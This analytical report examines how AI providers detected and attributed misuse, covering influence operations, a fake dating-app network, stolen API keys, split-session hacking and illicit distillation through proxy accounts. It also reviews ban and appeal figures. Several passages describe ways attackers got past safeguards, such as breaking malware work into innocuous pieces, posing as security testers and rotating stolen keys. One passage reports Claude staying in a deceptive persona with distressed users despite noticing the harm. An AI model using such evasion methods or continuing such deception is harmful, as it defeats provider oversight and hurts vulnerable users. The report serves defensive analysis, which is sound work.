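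When long instructions recur almost verbatim across accounts, they are better evidence of a common operator than a shared topic is, since two people are unlikely to write them independently. But people can also pass instructions on. One actor in Anthropic's influence cases was building a course to teach the workflow, and anyone who took it might have ended up with the same files.

One person in northern Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a political party. A custom program requested every batch in the same format, with 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. That format would have made the network easier to spot. Anthropic lists it among the signs of the operation but doesn't explain how it linked the 29 accounts. It banned the accounts and found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

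### Fake institutes and invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is unusual in hinting at how the investigation began. Investigators started with AI-generated social media posts, although OpenAI doesn't say whether they noticed them in ChatGPT or on the social networks. The posts led them to a cluster of accounts that very likely originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The users wrote in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of their native language.

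Most of the evidence against the institute came from its public website. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined there were copies of work published elsewhere. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts. A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators.

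OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two more cases of this type. In the Russian case, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", the operators appeared to run a research centre on Latin America through an invented person named Mia Clark. They wrote in Russian, used VPNs and had ChatGPT prepare reports for an unknown superior. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University and thinks this shortcut helped get them caught.

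Such reports can be unreliable because people exaggerate to their bosses. According to NPR, the operators took credit for events they hadn't caused, so OpenAI had to check their claims against other sources. One claim was that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event at a school, which confirms that it took place but doesn't by itself establish who was behind it.

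OpenAI did not name a culprit. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the company saw signs of a connection to Politology. This organisation is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. Anthropic linked one of its own cases, a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, to the same organisation. The two findings support each other a little, but both companies may have used the same public research about Politology.

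Dark Clark also had staff in Latin America who apparently thought they were doing honest research. If any of them used ChatGPT for that work, their questions would have matched the operation's topics, and they might have exchanged documents with its managers. An account graph could easily have grouped them with the people who deceived them.

The Iranian case, "Bogus Bylines", involved seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. Antoniuk reports that the users wrote mainly in Persian, connected through VPNs and had ChatGPT polish articles and draft pitches to editors. They also asked for batches of social media comments. OpenAI thought it plausible that a firm for hire was responsible but couldn't identify one.

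Outsiders could check much of this case because the articles were public. NBC News found at least 21 of them at the Middle East Monitor under four of the invented names, and the Monitor later took down the author pages. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that one of the names, Michael Harrison, had already appeared in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The match is a good lead, but the name is too common to prove that the same people ran both campaigns.

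Neither Antoniuk nor NPR reports what first led OpenAI to the two clusters. The company banned the accounts. It also shared information on both cases with the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

### Where the leads come from

Anthropic discloses more about its leads, at least for influence operations. Two of the nine such cases in its 2026 report began with tips. The research project All Eyes on Wagner pointed the company to the operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI's warning about activity on its own platform led to the Kenyan case. OpenAI also used Anthropic's public reporting in 2025 to connect an operation to "A2Z", one of its own earlier cases.

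Anthropic credits two more cases to "internal detections" and the other five to its investigations. It doesn't say what prompted those investigations, which could have been a cluster, a classifier, a news story or a hunch.

The nine cases also show a limit of comparing accounts. Anthropic attributes five of them to a single Claude account each, so there was no network of Claude accounts to find. In one case, a French advertising agency used its account to write for about 70 fake news sites, which more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted. Investigators connected the sites through their shared hosting and through almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, published within three minutes of each other. This evidence lay outside Claude, where Anthropic has no logs and depends on public sources and partners.

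### A dating network that looked like role-play

A fraud case in the same report involved far more traffic. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but Claude played most of the people users could talk to. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas and at least 25,000 people who talked to them. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, nearly two a second. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which made the personas more believable.

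Any single exchange looked like ordinary role-play. The system prompt (the standing instructions an app sends with its users' messages) resembled that of a companion app, where customers knowingly chat with an AI character. The fraud was in the advertising and payments, which did not appear in Claude's conversations. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some with people who were seriously ill or in distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

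The prompt contained some clues, since it told the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. A provider could search for such instructions, but it would also find games and interactive novels whose players know the characters aren't real. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at the app and at what its developer promises users.

Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including a set of throwaway organisations and accounts held by its employees. Most got access through Chinese resellers. The report doesn't give the number of organisations or explain what first drew attention to them or how investigators linked them to the studio. Anthropic cites the studio's developer documentation without explaining how it was obtained. Employees may have shared it with Claude, since the studio also used Claude to build the apps. Anthropic names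 several apps but not the studio, and it doesn't state a level of confidence. It shared its findings with other AI companies, whose models the studio had used for images and suggested replies, and with Apple and Google, which run the app stores.

The investigation also affected the victims' privacy. The sampled exchanges contained messages the victims had written to someone they hoped to meet, and they had no reason to think an AI company might examine them.

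### Abuse under an innocent customer's name

In the cases so far, the abusers controlled the accounts they used. Some criminals instead use stolen API keys, so their requests reach the provider under a paying customer's name. Anthropic points out that criminals can sell a stolen key, use it to get computing power at the victim's expense, and make their activity look like the owner's.

In several hacking cases in the report, the attackers used stolen AI keys. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys during intrusions and switched their own work to them, using one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Russian-speaking extortionist took the keys of a company that sells AI services and used them to keep attacking that company and others. A French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating through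 them so that the requests blended in with the owners' requests. Anthropic stresses that the thieves took all these keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

Stolen keys weaken most of the methods described earlier. Suppose a company sends 50,000 requests a day and a thief adds 500. About 99% of the account's traffic is still ordinary, so the share of bad requests would barely rise. A summary of the account's history would describe a legitimate business with some unusual activity. An account graph would be worse, because it would link the thief's activity to the company's payment card, its staff and perhaps its other accounts.

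The thief's habits are a better sign that a key has been stolen. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen key to continue building an online shop for stolen payment cards. If the same unfinished project turns up under the keys of unrelated companies, one person most likely has several keys. A provider can notice this only by comparing stored requests from different customers. A sudden change in language or working hours might also help, but a company that hires a contractor abroad would show the same change.

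Anthropic doesn't say which of these signs it used, or what first drew its attention to any of the three cases. It describes the activist as a single person without explaining why, and doesn't identify the activist or the extortionist. It banned the accounts of the ShinyHunters affiliates and worked with authorities, industry partners and victims. It doesn't say whether any customer lost access because of how a thief used the customer's key.

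Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 began in July 2024, when the company noticed that customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI service were being used to produce content that broke its rules. It established only later that someone had stolen the keys. According to Microsoft, members of the group had collected exposed credentials, built a tool for using them and sold access to others. Some of the buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The abuse appeared under many customers' names, but the shared tool and the service that relayed its requests linked it.

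Microsoft sued in December 2024, and a court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. Members then discussed the case in channels Microsoft was monitoring, and some wrote to its lawyers to blame each other. By February 2025 the company had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. These are allegations by one party to a lawsuit, but they are much more specific than a label like "a Russian-speaking actor", and they rest on evidence that no analysis of prompts could have supplied.

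### Attacks split across sessions

An attacker can also hide a large operation by splitting it into small requests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations in which Claude did most of the hacking. The operators gave it one technical task at a time and presented the work as legitimate security testing. Consultants hired to test a company's defences make many of the same requests, so a reviewer who saw only one session would have had little reason to object. Investigators recognised the campaign once they put the sessions together.

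Anthropic said it had detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, without specifying what alerted it. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but didn't publish the evidence for that judgement or explain how it had linked the accounts to one another. Its 2026 report refers more cautiously to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign".

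A later case gives some idea of how much attackers gain by splitting up their work. An Iranian malware developer used free Claude accounts spread over 16 organisations, each with a single user. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for these pieces, but a low rate would be unsurprising because most of them were ordinary web development.

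Combining sessions can also draw in harmless work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing software for armed drones, and found that eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. It banned "accounts associated with the actors" but doesn't say whether that included the eight. If it did, Anthropic banned those eight because of whose accounts they were rather than how they had been used.

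### The linking evidence by case

| Case | First lead | What tied the activity together | Evidence from outside the provider | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Not stated | Chinese prompts, VPNs, work reports | Matching posts on X | Likely a private company working for provincial governments |
| Tech and Tariffs | Not stated | Chinese prompts, VPNs, official vocabulary, bulk orders | Matching posts, reposts and timing on X | Likely served Chinese state interests; institution unknown |
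| Burke Institute | AI-generated posts | Russian prompts, VPNs, promotion of one website | Copied articles; experts who had never heard of the institute | Very likely Russian; operators unknown |
| Dark Clark | Not reported | Russian prompts, VPNs, internal reports | Press report of a school event in Peru | Russian; possible link to Politology |
| Bogus Bylines | Not reported | Persian prompts, VPNs, seven invented authors | Published articles; one name already known from a Meta case | Iranian; possibly a firm for hire |
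| Iranian opposition network | Internal investigation | Shared AI agent and instruction files | Staff roles at the group's media outlets | Linked to the People's Mojahedin; central control unverified |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Internal investigation | Fixed batch format; link between the 29 accounts not explained | Matching videos on social media | One person; no proof of party involvement |
| Dating apps | Not stated | Reseller access, throwaway organisations, employees' accounts; method not explained | None described | Unnamed studio in China |
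| ShinyHunters affiliates | Not stated | Similar approaches and objectives | None described for the link | Suspected affiliates |
| Activist with stolen keys | Not stated | Not stated | None described for the link | One French speaker, unnamed |
| Extortionist with stolen keys | Not stated | Same infrastructure in a later campaign | None described for the link | One Russian speaker, unnamed |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Unspecified suspicious activity | Related tasks across sessions; account links not published | Not published | Chinese state group, "high confidence" |
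| Storm-2139 | Forbidden content made with customers' keys | Common tool and relay service | Seized website; members' own messages | Four named defendants |

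## Case reports on distillation and resold access

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but providers call it illicit when someone else distils their models covertly and without permission. Illicit distillation leaves more traces than propaganda or fraud because training takes so many examples. The largest campaign Anthropic has measured sent more requests to Claude on its busiest day than the dating-app studio sent in two weeks.

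The requests also tend to look alike. Engineers building a training set usually want thousands of answers in one format, so a program inserts each task into the same prompt template. Chinese labs need accounts that aren't in their names, because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The labs can get these from a proxy service, which resells or forwards access to a model, often through thousands of accounts opened with false identities or stolen cards.

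Unauthorised resale also uses large pools of accounts, but the traffic is more mixed, and many of the buyers are harmless. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer indirect access to the official models, and surveys 187 academic papers to see how commonly researchers use them. It notes that official access can be expensive or unavailable in a researcher's country. Some of the services it audited seem to have given buyers a different model from the one they paid for.

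### The February disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so the daily rate is unknown. Each account would have averaged about 22 exchanges a day over one month, or fewer than four a day over six months, which is no more than many ordinary users have.

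Usage also varied widely around the average. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Moonshot's 3.4 million came from hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged thousands each.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns with high confidence, citing IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times, as if a program were spreading one workload across them. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

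Shared payments and timing link accounts to each other but don't reveal which company is behind them. To identify the company, Anthropic relied mainly on request metadata, which it traced to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic didn't say what the metadata contained. If the metadata can identify a researcher who was trying to hide, it could presumably identify many honest customers too.

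In MiniMax's case, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic there within 24 hours. The switch is weak evidence on its own, since honest developers also move to new models on release day.

### Templates at scale

Anthropic published an approximation of one of the prompts, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. A consultant could send the same prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

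A template that recurs tens of thousands of times is much easier to find than the kettle network in the earlier example, which would send a thousand requests a day. It is also harder to explain as coincidence, but it may still have an innocent explanation. A software company might build a prompt into a product that thousands of customers run with their own API keys, so all their requests would contain the same text. Companies that test models also send long lists of similar tasks, and *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found that such testing can look exactly like distillation.

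The template's instructions can help a provider separate these cases, as can the customer's willingness to explain the template. A software company can explain it by showing the provider its product, which a distiller who has opened accounts under false names can't do.

### Alibaba and Moonshot compared

In September 2026, Anthropic described further campaigns, which it attributed to seven Chinese labs. The largest was by Alibaba, which Anthropic says had over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to help train its Qwen models. Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to each request. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

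According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Dividing the exchanges by the number of accounts and days gives the daily load on an average account:

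$$\text{Alibaba: } \frac{3{,}000{,}000}{3{,}500 \times 1} \approx 857 \qquad \text{Moonshot: } \frac{300{,}000}{5{,}380 \times 10} \approx 5.6$$

Anthropic published enough figures to do the same for two other campaigns, one by Xiaomi and one by Zhipu, a lab that uses the name Z.ai outside China. In an earlier letter to two US senators, Anthropic gave a second figure for Alibaba. All these figures are approximate.

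| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 850 |
| Zhipu, one data pipeline | 770,000 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 5.6 |

A rate of 850 a day means one request every 100 seconds, day and night. No person types that much, though an app with many users could easily send more. The Alibaba accounts stand out because thousands of supposedly separate customers combined such a high rate with the same fixed prompt, and at least one large group of them also used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Even simple text matching could have grouped their requests.

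Moonshot's accounts each sent five or six requests a day, about as many as someone who uses a chatbot at work. Real people wrote the requests in their own words and on their own subjects, so the requests shared no template beyond whatever their software added. As Khilar argues, a monitor that checks only the queries may be unable to tell such traffic from ordinary use. The provider then has to rely on metadata, such as payments and network addresses. Anthropic hasn't said which signals it used to find Moonshot's accounts.

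The two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), the letter gave a count of 28.8 million exchanges from about 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's September report describes two main pools of accounts, but gives a size only for the first, which held nearly 5,000. If the letter's count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after June 5, at more than 2 million a day, and the campaign grew several times larger after Anthropic had found it. Otherwise, Anthropic's first count missed a large part of the traffic.

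### What a pool of accounts proves

Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic concludes that one proxy network often serves several organisations. Its February disclosure describes a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

This limits what a provider can prove from an account graph. If a thousand accounts share payment cards and network addresses, the provider has probably found a reseller, but it still doesn't know who the reseller's customers are. To tell the customers apart, it needs evidence from the requests themselves, such as Alibaba's fixed prompt. A provider could follow that prompt from one pool of accounts to another, even if the pools shared no payment details.

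A company can distill a model without using any accounts. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Those people had used apps or routing services that logged their conversations and sold them. Comparing accounts would not reveal the buyer. Anthropic may have learned of the purchase because SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software, much as the propaganda teams exposed themselves by asking ChatGPT to polish their work reports.

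Anthropic also says MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which Anthropic takes as evidence that it was meant to harvest exchanges. The limited selection could also mean that MiniMax wanted to earn money by selling the models customers asked for. The hidden ownership is suspicious under either explanation, but Anthropic hasn't published direct evidence that MiniMax trained on this service's exchanges.

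### Acting against a whole network

When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Alibaba must have lost the money and effort it had put into creating the banned accounts, but the ban didn't end the campaign.

Anthropic now tries to attribute a whole proxy network to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning accounts one at a time. Banning a single account alerts the operator that it was detected and leaves the other accounts running. But while investigators map the network, the lab using it keeps collecting data. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's earlier campaign while it was still going on, and hasn't said how long it watched before blocking it.

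A wider ban also affects more bystanders. A proxy network's customers may include students and researchers who can't buy access where they live. They are breaking Anthropic's rules, but they aren't training a competitor. If a network uses stolen API keys, a careless ban could also cut off the keys' owners.

Anthropic has also added classifiers to look for attempts to extract training data. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to such a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. If it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, which also reduces their privacy. It had already tightened the checks for student, start-up and security-research accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often.

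Anthropic has also changed the product so that Claude summarises its internal reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can't change the earlier parts of a conversation in certain ways. These measures work even when Anthropic doesn't recognise a campaign, but they apply to honest customers too, who can no longer use a detailed record of the reasoning to check the model's answers.

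Some evidence suggests that such defences make a difference. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. But Zhipu's staff then switched to distilling Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, explicitly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A provider that detects a campaign after tens of millions of exchanges may therefore be too late to prevent much of the harm. A lab willing to accept a smaller gain could also send fewer requests, which would make volume a less reliable warning sign.

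### Google and OpenAI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The broad range of questions suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and reduced the risk. It doesn't say how many accounts were involved, so the number of prompts per account is unknown. Google also found such attempts by companies and researchers around the world, not only in China.

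In a later report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a market in tools that register accounts automatically and pool many of them behind one connection. It recommends that providers analyse network data associated with the services that combine accounts. This analysis doesn't depend on what users ask the models. But businesses also use services like these for legitimate reasons, such as managing access to several models in one place.

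OpenAI had been trying to block distillation for some time. In a February memo to a congressional committee, it said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, The News reported. According to Taipei Times (2026), the memo suggested that OpenAI's efforts hadn't eliminated distillation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes a campaign whose first known activity was in early July. The operators tried to obtain the models' hidden reasoning, but OpenAI says they never gained direct access to stored user conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic's findings about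 Moonshot make the claim more plausible. However, providers exchange information about such cases, so the two accusations may not be fully independent.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. The company closes whole networks of accounts at once. A Chinese technology report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), compares this practice to collective punishment.

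To test why its hidden reasoning is worth protecting, OpenAI also trained copies of one student model on either the full reasoning or the summaries and final answers that users see. The students trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI therefore has a safety reason to hide the reasoning, as well as a commercial one.

In another internal test, six AI models tried to extract hidden reasoning. Their average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). That is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried, but the test didn't measure how well OpenAI finds networks of accounts, and a lab can still train on the visible answers.

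机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that in early November OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. Under rules due to take effect later that month, intermediaries would need approval to offer access to OpenAI's models. The limits make a large pool of accounts more expensive to run, but they can also inconvenience a family or small firm that pays for everyone with one card.

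### The US government's advisory

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made similar accusations. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies spread their requests over several providers and routes, and automatically switch routes when one is blocked. Alibaba's move to a second pool of accounts fits this description.

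The agencies have sources that an AI company lacks, so their agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI lends the companies' claims some support. But the advisory gives dates that can't be right. It says that DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but two of the models it lists, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, didn't come out until August and September 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

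They recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than their price would suggest. They also recommend that providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries compare their findings. This would help detect networks that spread their work across several companies, but it would also give more organisations information about customers, including those wrongly suspected.

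Another recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that they are less useful as training data. Google already has defences that can make a student model perform worse. This could be worse than a ban for a wrongly suspected customer, who would notice a ban and could appeal it, but may never notice slightly degraded answers. Another problem is that relays would pass the degraded answers on to people who think they are using Kimi.

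Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that the leading companies detect misuse with "mixed success" and must balance preventing it against keeping their products easy to access. The distillation cases fit this assessment. Anthropic could probably stop most proxy accounts by thoroughly checking every new customer's identity, but it would lose many honest customers and collect far more personal data.

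### How the accused companies have replied

The companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who attributes the accusations to "technological hegemony anxiety" and says that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but its complaint is about fake accounts and covert access, which Tian's reply doesn't address.

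The News reports that DeepSeek and its parent company didn't immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's memo. The Chinese government rejected the claims in the US advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

The accused labs' silence doesn't confirm the claims, and the accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these labs, and Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Its figures for accounts and exchanges come from logs that no outsider has publicly examined. The broad claim that Chinese labs distilled American models through proxy services is well supported, since two rival companies and three government agencies make it. The exact totals and the linking of particular accounts to particular labs depend much more on trusting Anthropic.

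### Users who never chose Claude

Relays put average users at risk by sending their messages to a company they never chose. Google's February report said that distillation doesn't typically put them at risk, which may be true when a lab writes its own prompts.

Anthropic says DeepSeek also relayed requests, mainly from people who reached its models through certain coding tools. Xiaomi instead saved its users' conversations with its own models and later replayed them through Claude. These conversations were in at least a dozen languages and included names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. Many of the conversations had come through routing services that are popular in the United States and Europe, though Anthropic found no indication that they included Americans' data.

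Anthropic's investigators examined some of this material, and the company described several users in its public report. One user, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded camera footage to analyse one person's movements. An engineer at a large state-owned company had revealed internal code and working passwords. Others had shared a technology company's plans for a major AI project, passwords for a Russian government database and work on a police system.

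Good arguments support what Anthropic did. It didn't ask for the data, and it could hardly have recognised a relay without looking at some of the requests. The users had no way to discover the practice, so most would probably have learned of it only through a public warning. Concrete examples also make the accusation harder to dismiss than a total alone would. Anthropic didn't name the individuals, and people who build surveillance systems have a weaker claim to secrecy than people who ask about their health.

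But the users whose requests were relayed had never accepted Anthropic's terms or had a chance to read its privacy policy. Moonshot and DeepSeek breached their confidentiality first, but that doesn't give Anthropic permission to publish what it found. Leaving out a user's name may not be enough, because the report gives the city where the cameras were and the kinds of buildings they covered, and the user's employer might well recognise the case. An engineer who accidentally exposed a state company's passwords could be punished for it. The person in the camera footage wasn't a user of any AI model and had no say.

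Anthropic's research on Clio applied a stricter standard, which some of the published descriptions would probably fail because they could identify a small group. The company could have warned the public how serious the exposure was without pointing to anyone in particular, for instance by reporting only that relayed requests contained surveillance footage, passwords and confidential business plans.

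Anthropic had email addresses for some of the people in Xiaomi's data, but it hasn't said whether it tried to notify anyone. Contacting the users directly would have been difficult, and a message from an American company could cause trouble for someone in China or Russia. Anthropic also hasn't said how many relayed conversations its staff read or how long it will keep those conversations.

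## Enforcement figures, wrongful bans and outside checks

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) page, updated twice a year, also gives the number of appeals received and bans reversed. Unlike the case reports, these totals include every ban, but they are a poor measure of how well Anthropic finds coordinated misuse or how often it bans innocent people.

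### Four half-years of bans

The older figures come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
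| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The totals mix different cases. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on supported countries, so a student who connects from Shanghai through a VPN counts the same as an account in a fraud ring. The page doesn't include a count of bans that involved coordination. Even if all 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure on distillation were banned in that half-year, they would make up only about 0.2% of the bans.

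Anthropic doesn't explain the rise in bans in 2026. It may have more users, more abusers, better detectors or stricter location checks. The count can also rise because banned users open new accounts. A reseller who loses one account every day and replaces it adds about 180 bans in six months while staying in business.

Reversals rose even faster than bans, to about 25 times the previous figure, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, perhaps through a single faulty detector, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The share of banned accounts that appealed stayed at about 3.5%, which is a little surprising if most of the extra bans were of throwaway accounts, whose owners would rarely bother to appeal.

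### Why reversals don't give an error rate

To calculate the false positive rate for bans, we would need the number of wrongful bans and the number of innocent accounts, and Anthropic publishes neither.

The share of appeals that succeed covers only the few banned users who appealed. Innocent users have more reason to appeal than spammers do, so wrongful bans are probably more common among appealed bans than among all bans. But some innocent users never appeal, because they miss the notice or open another account. Reviewers may also reject a valid appeal by mistake or give a guilty user a second chance.

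Reversals per ban can understate the rate of wrongful bans, since this measure treats every ban without an appeal as correct. If each of the 42,000 reversals corrected a real mistake, Anthropic made at least 42,000 wrongful bans. If the bans that users didn't appeal were also wrong as often as those they did, the total was about 1.2 million.

If Anthropic had 200 million innocent accounts, a number chosen only for illustration, the false positive rate would be about 0.02% on the low estimate and 0.6% on the high one. The published figures are compatible with both rates. When abuse is rare, a difference that large can determine whether most of a detector's flags are correct.

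A provider could narrow the range by checking a random sample of its bans. If reviewers who hadn't made the original decisions re-examined 1,000 bans and found 20 wrong, the estimated share of wrongful bans would be 2%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. That would mean roughly 130,000 to 330,000 mistakes among 11.4 million bans. Staff would have to read more private conversations, but 1,000 accounts is few compared with the 398,000 appeals Anthropic received.

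### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government data requests and child-safety reports, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, requires OpenAI to publish moderation figures. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read these figures, but they are hard to use for counting bans, appeals or reversals.

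The figures cover EU users of five services: ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. They exclude the API, which software that spreads one task over many accounts would often use. OpenAI also counts a warning as a suspension, and if it takes two actions over one piece of content, it reports both. The suspension figures are therefore higher than the number of people locked out. Anthropic also publishes an EU report, but it covers only certain features of its chatbot.

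### A study of 832 caught accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The sample includes only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the tactics and techniques hackers use, so it isn't random.

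The team summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques and recorded 13,873 observations. It then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or possible harm.

The share of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

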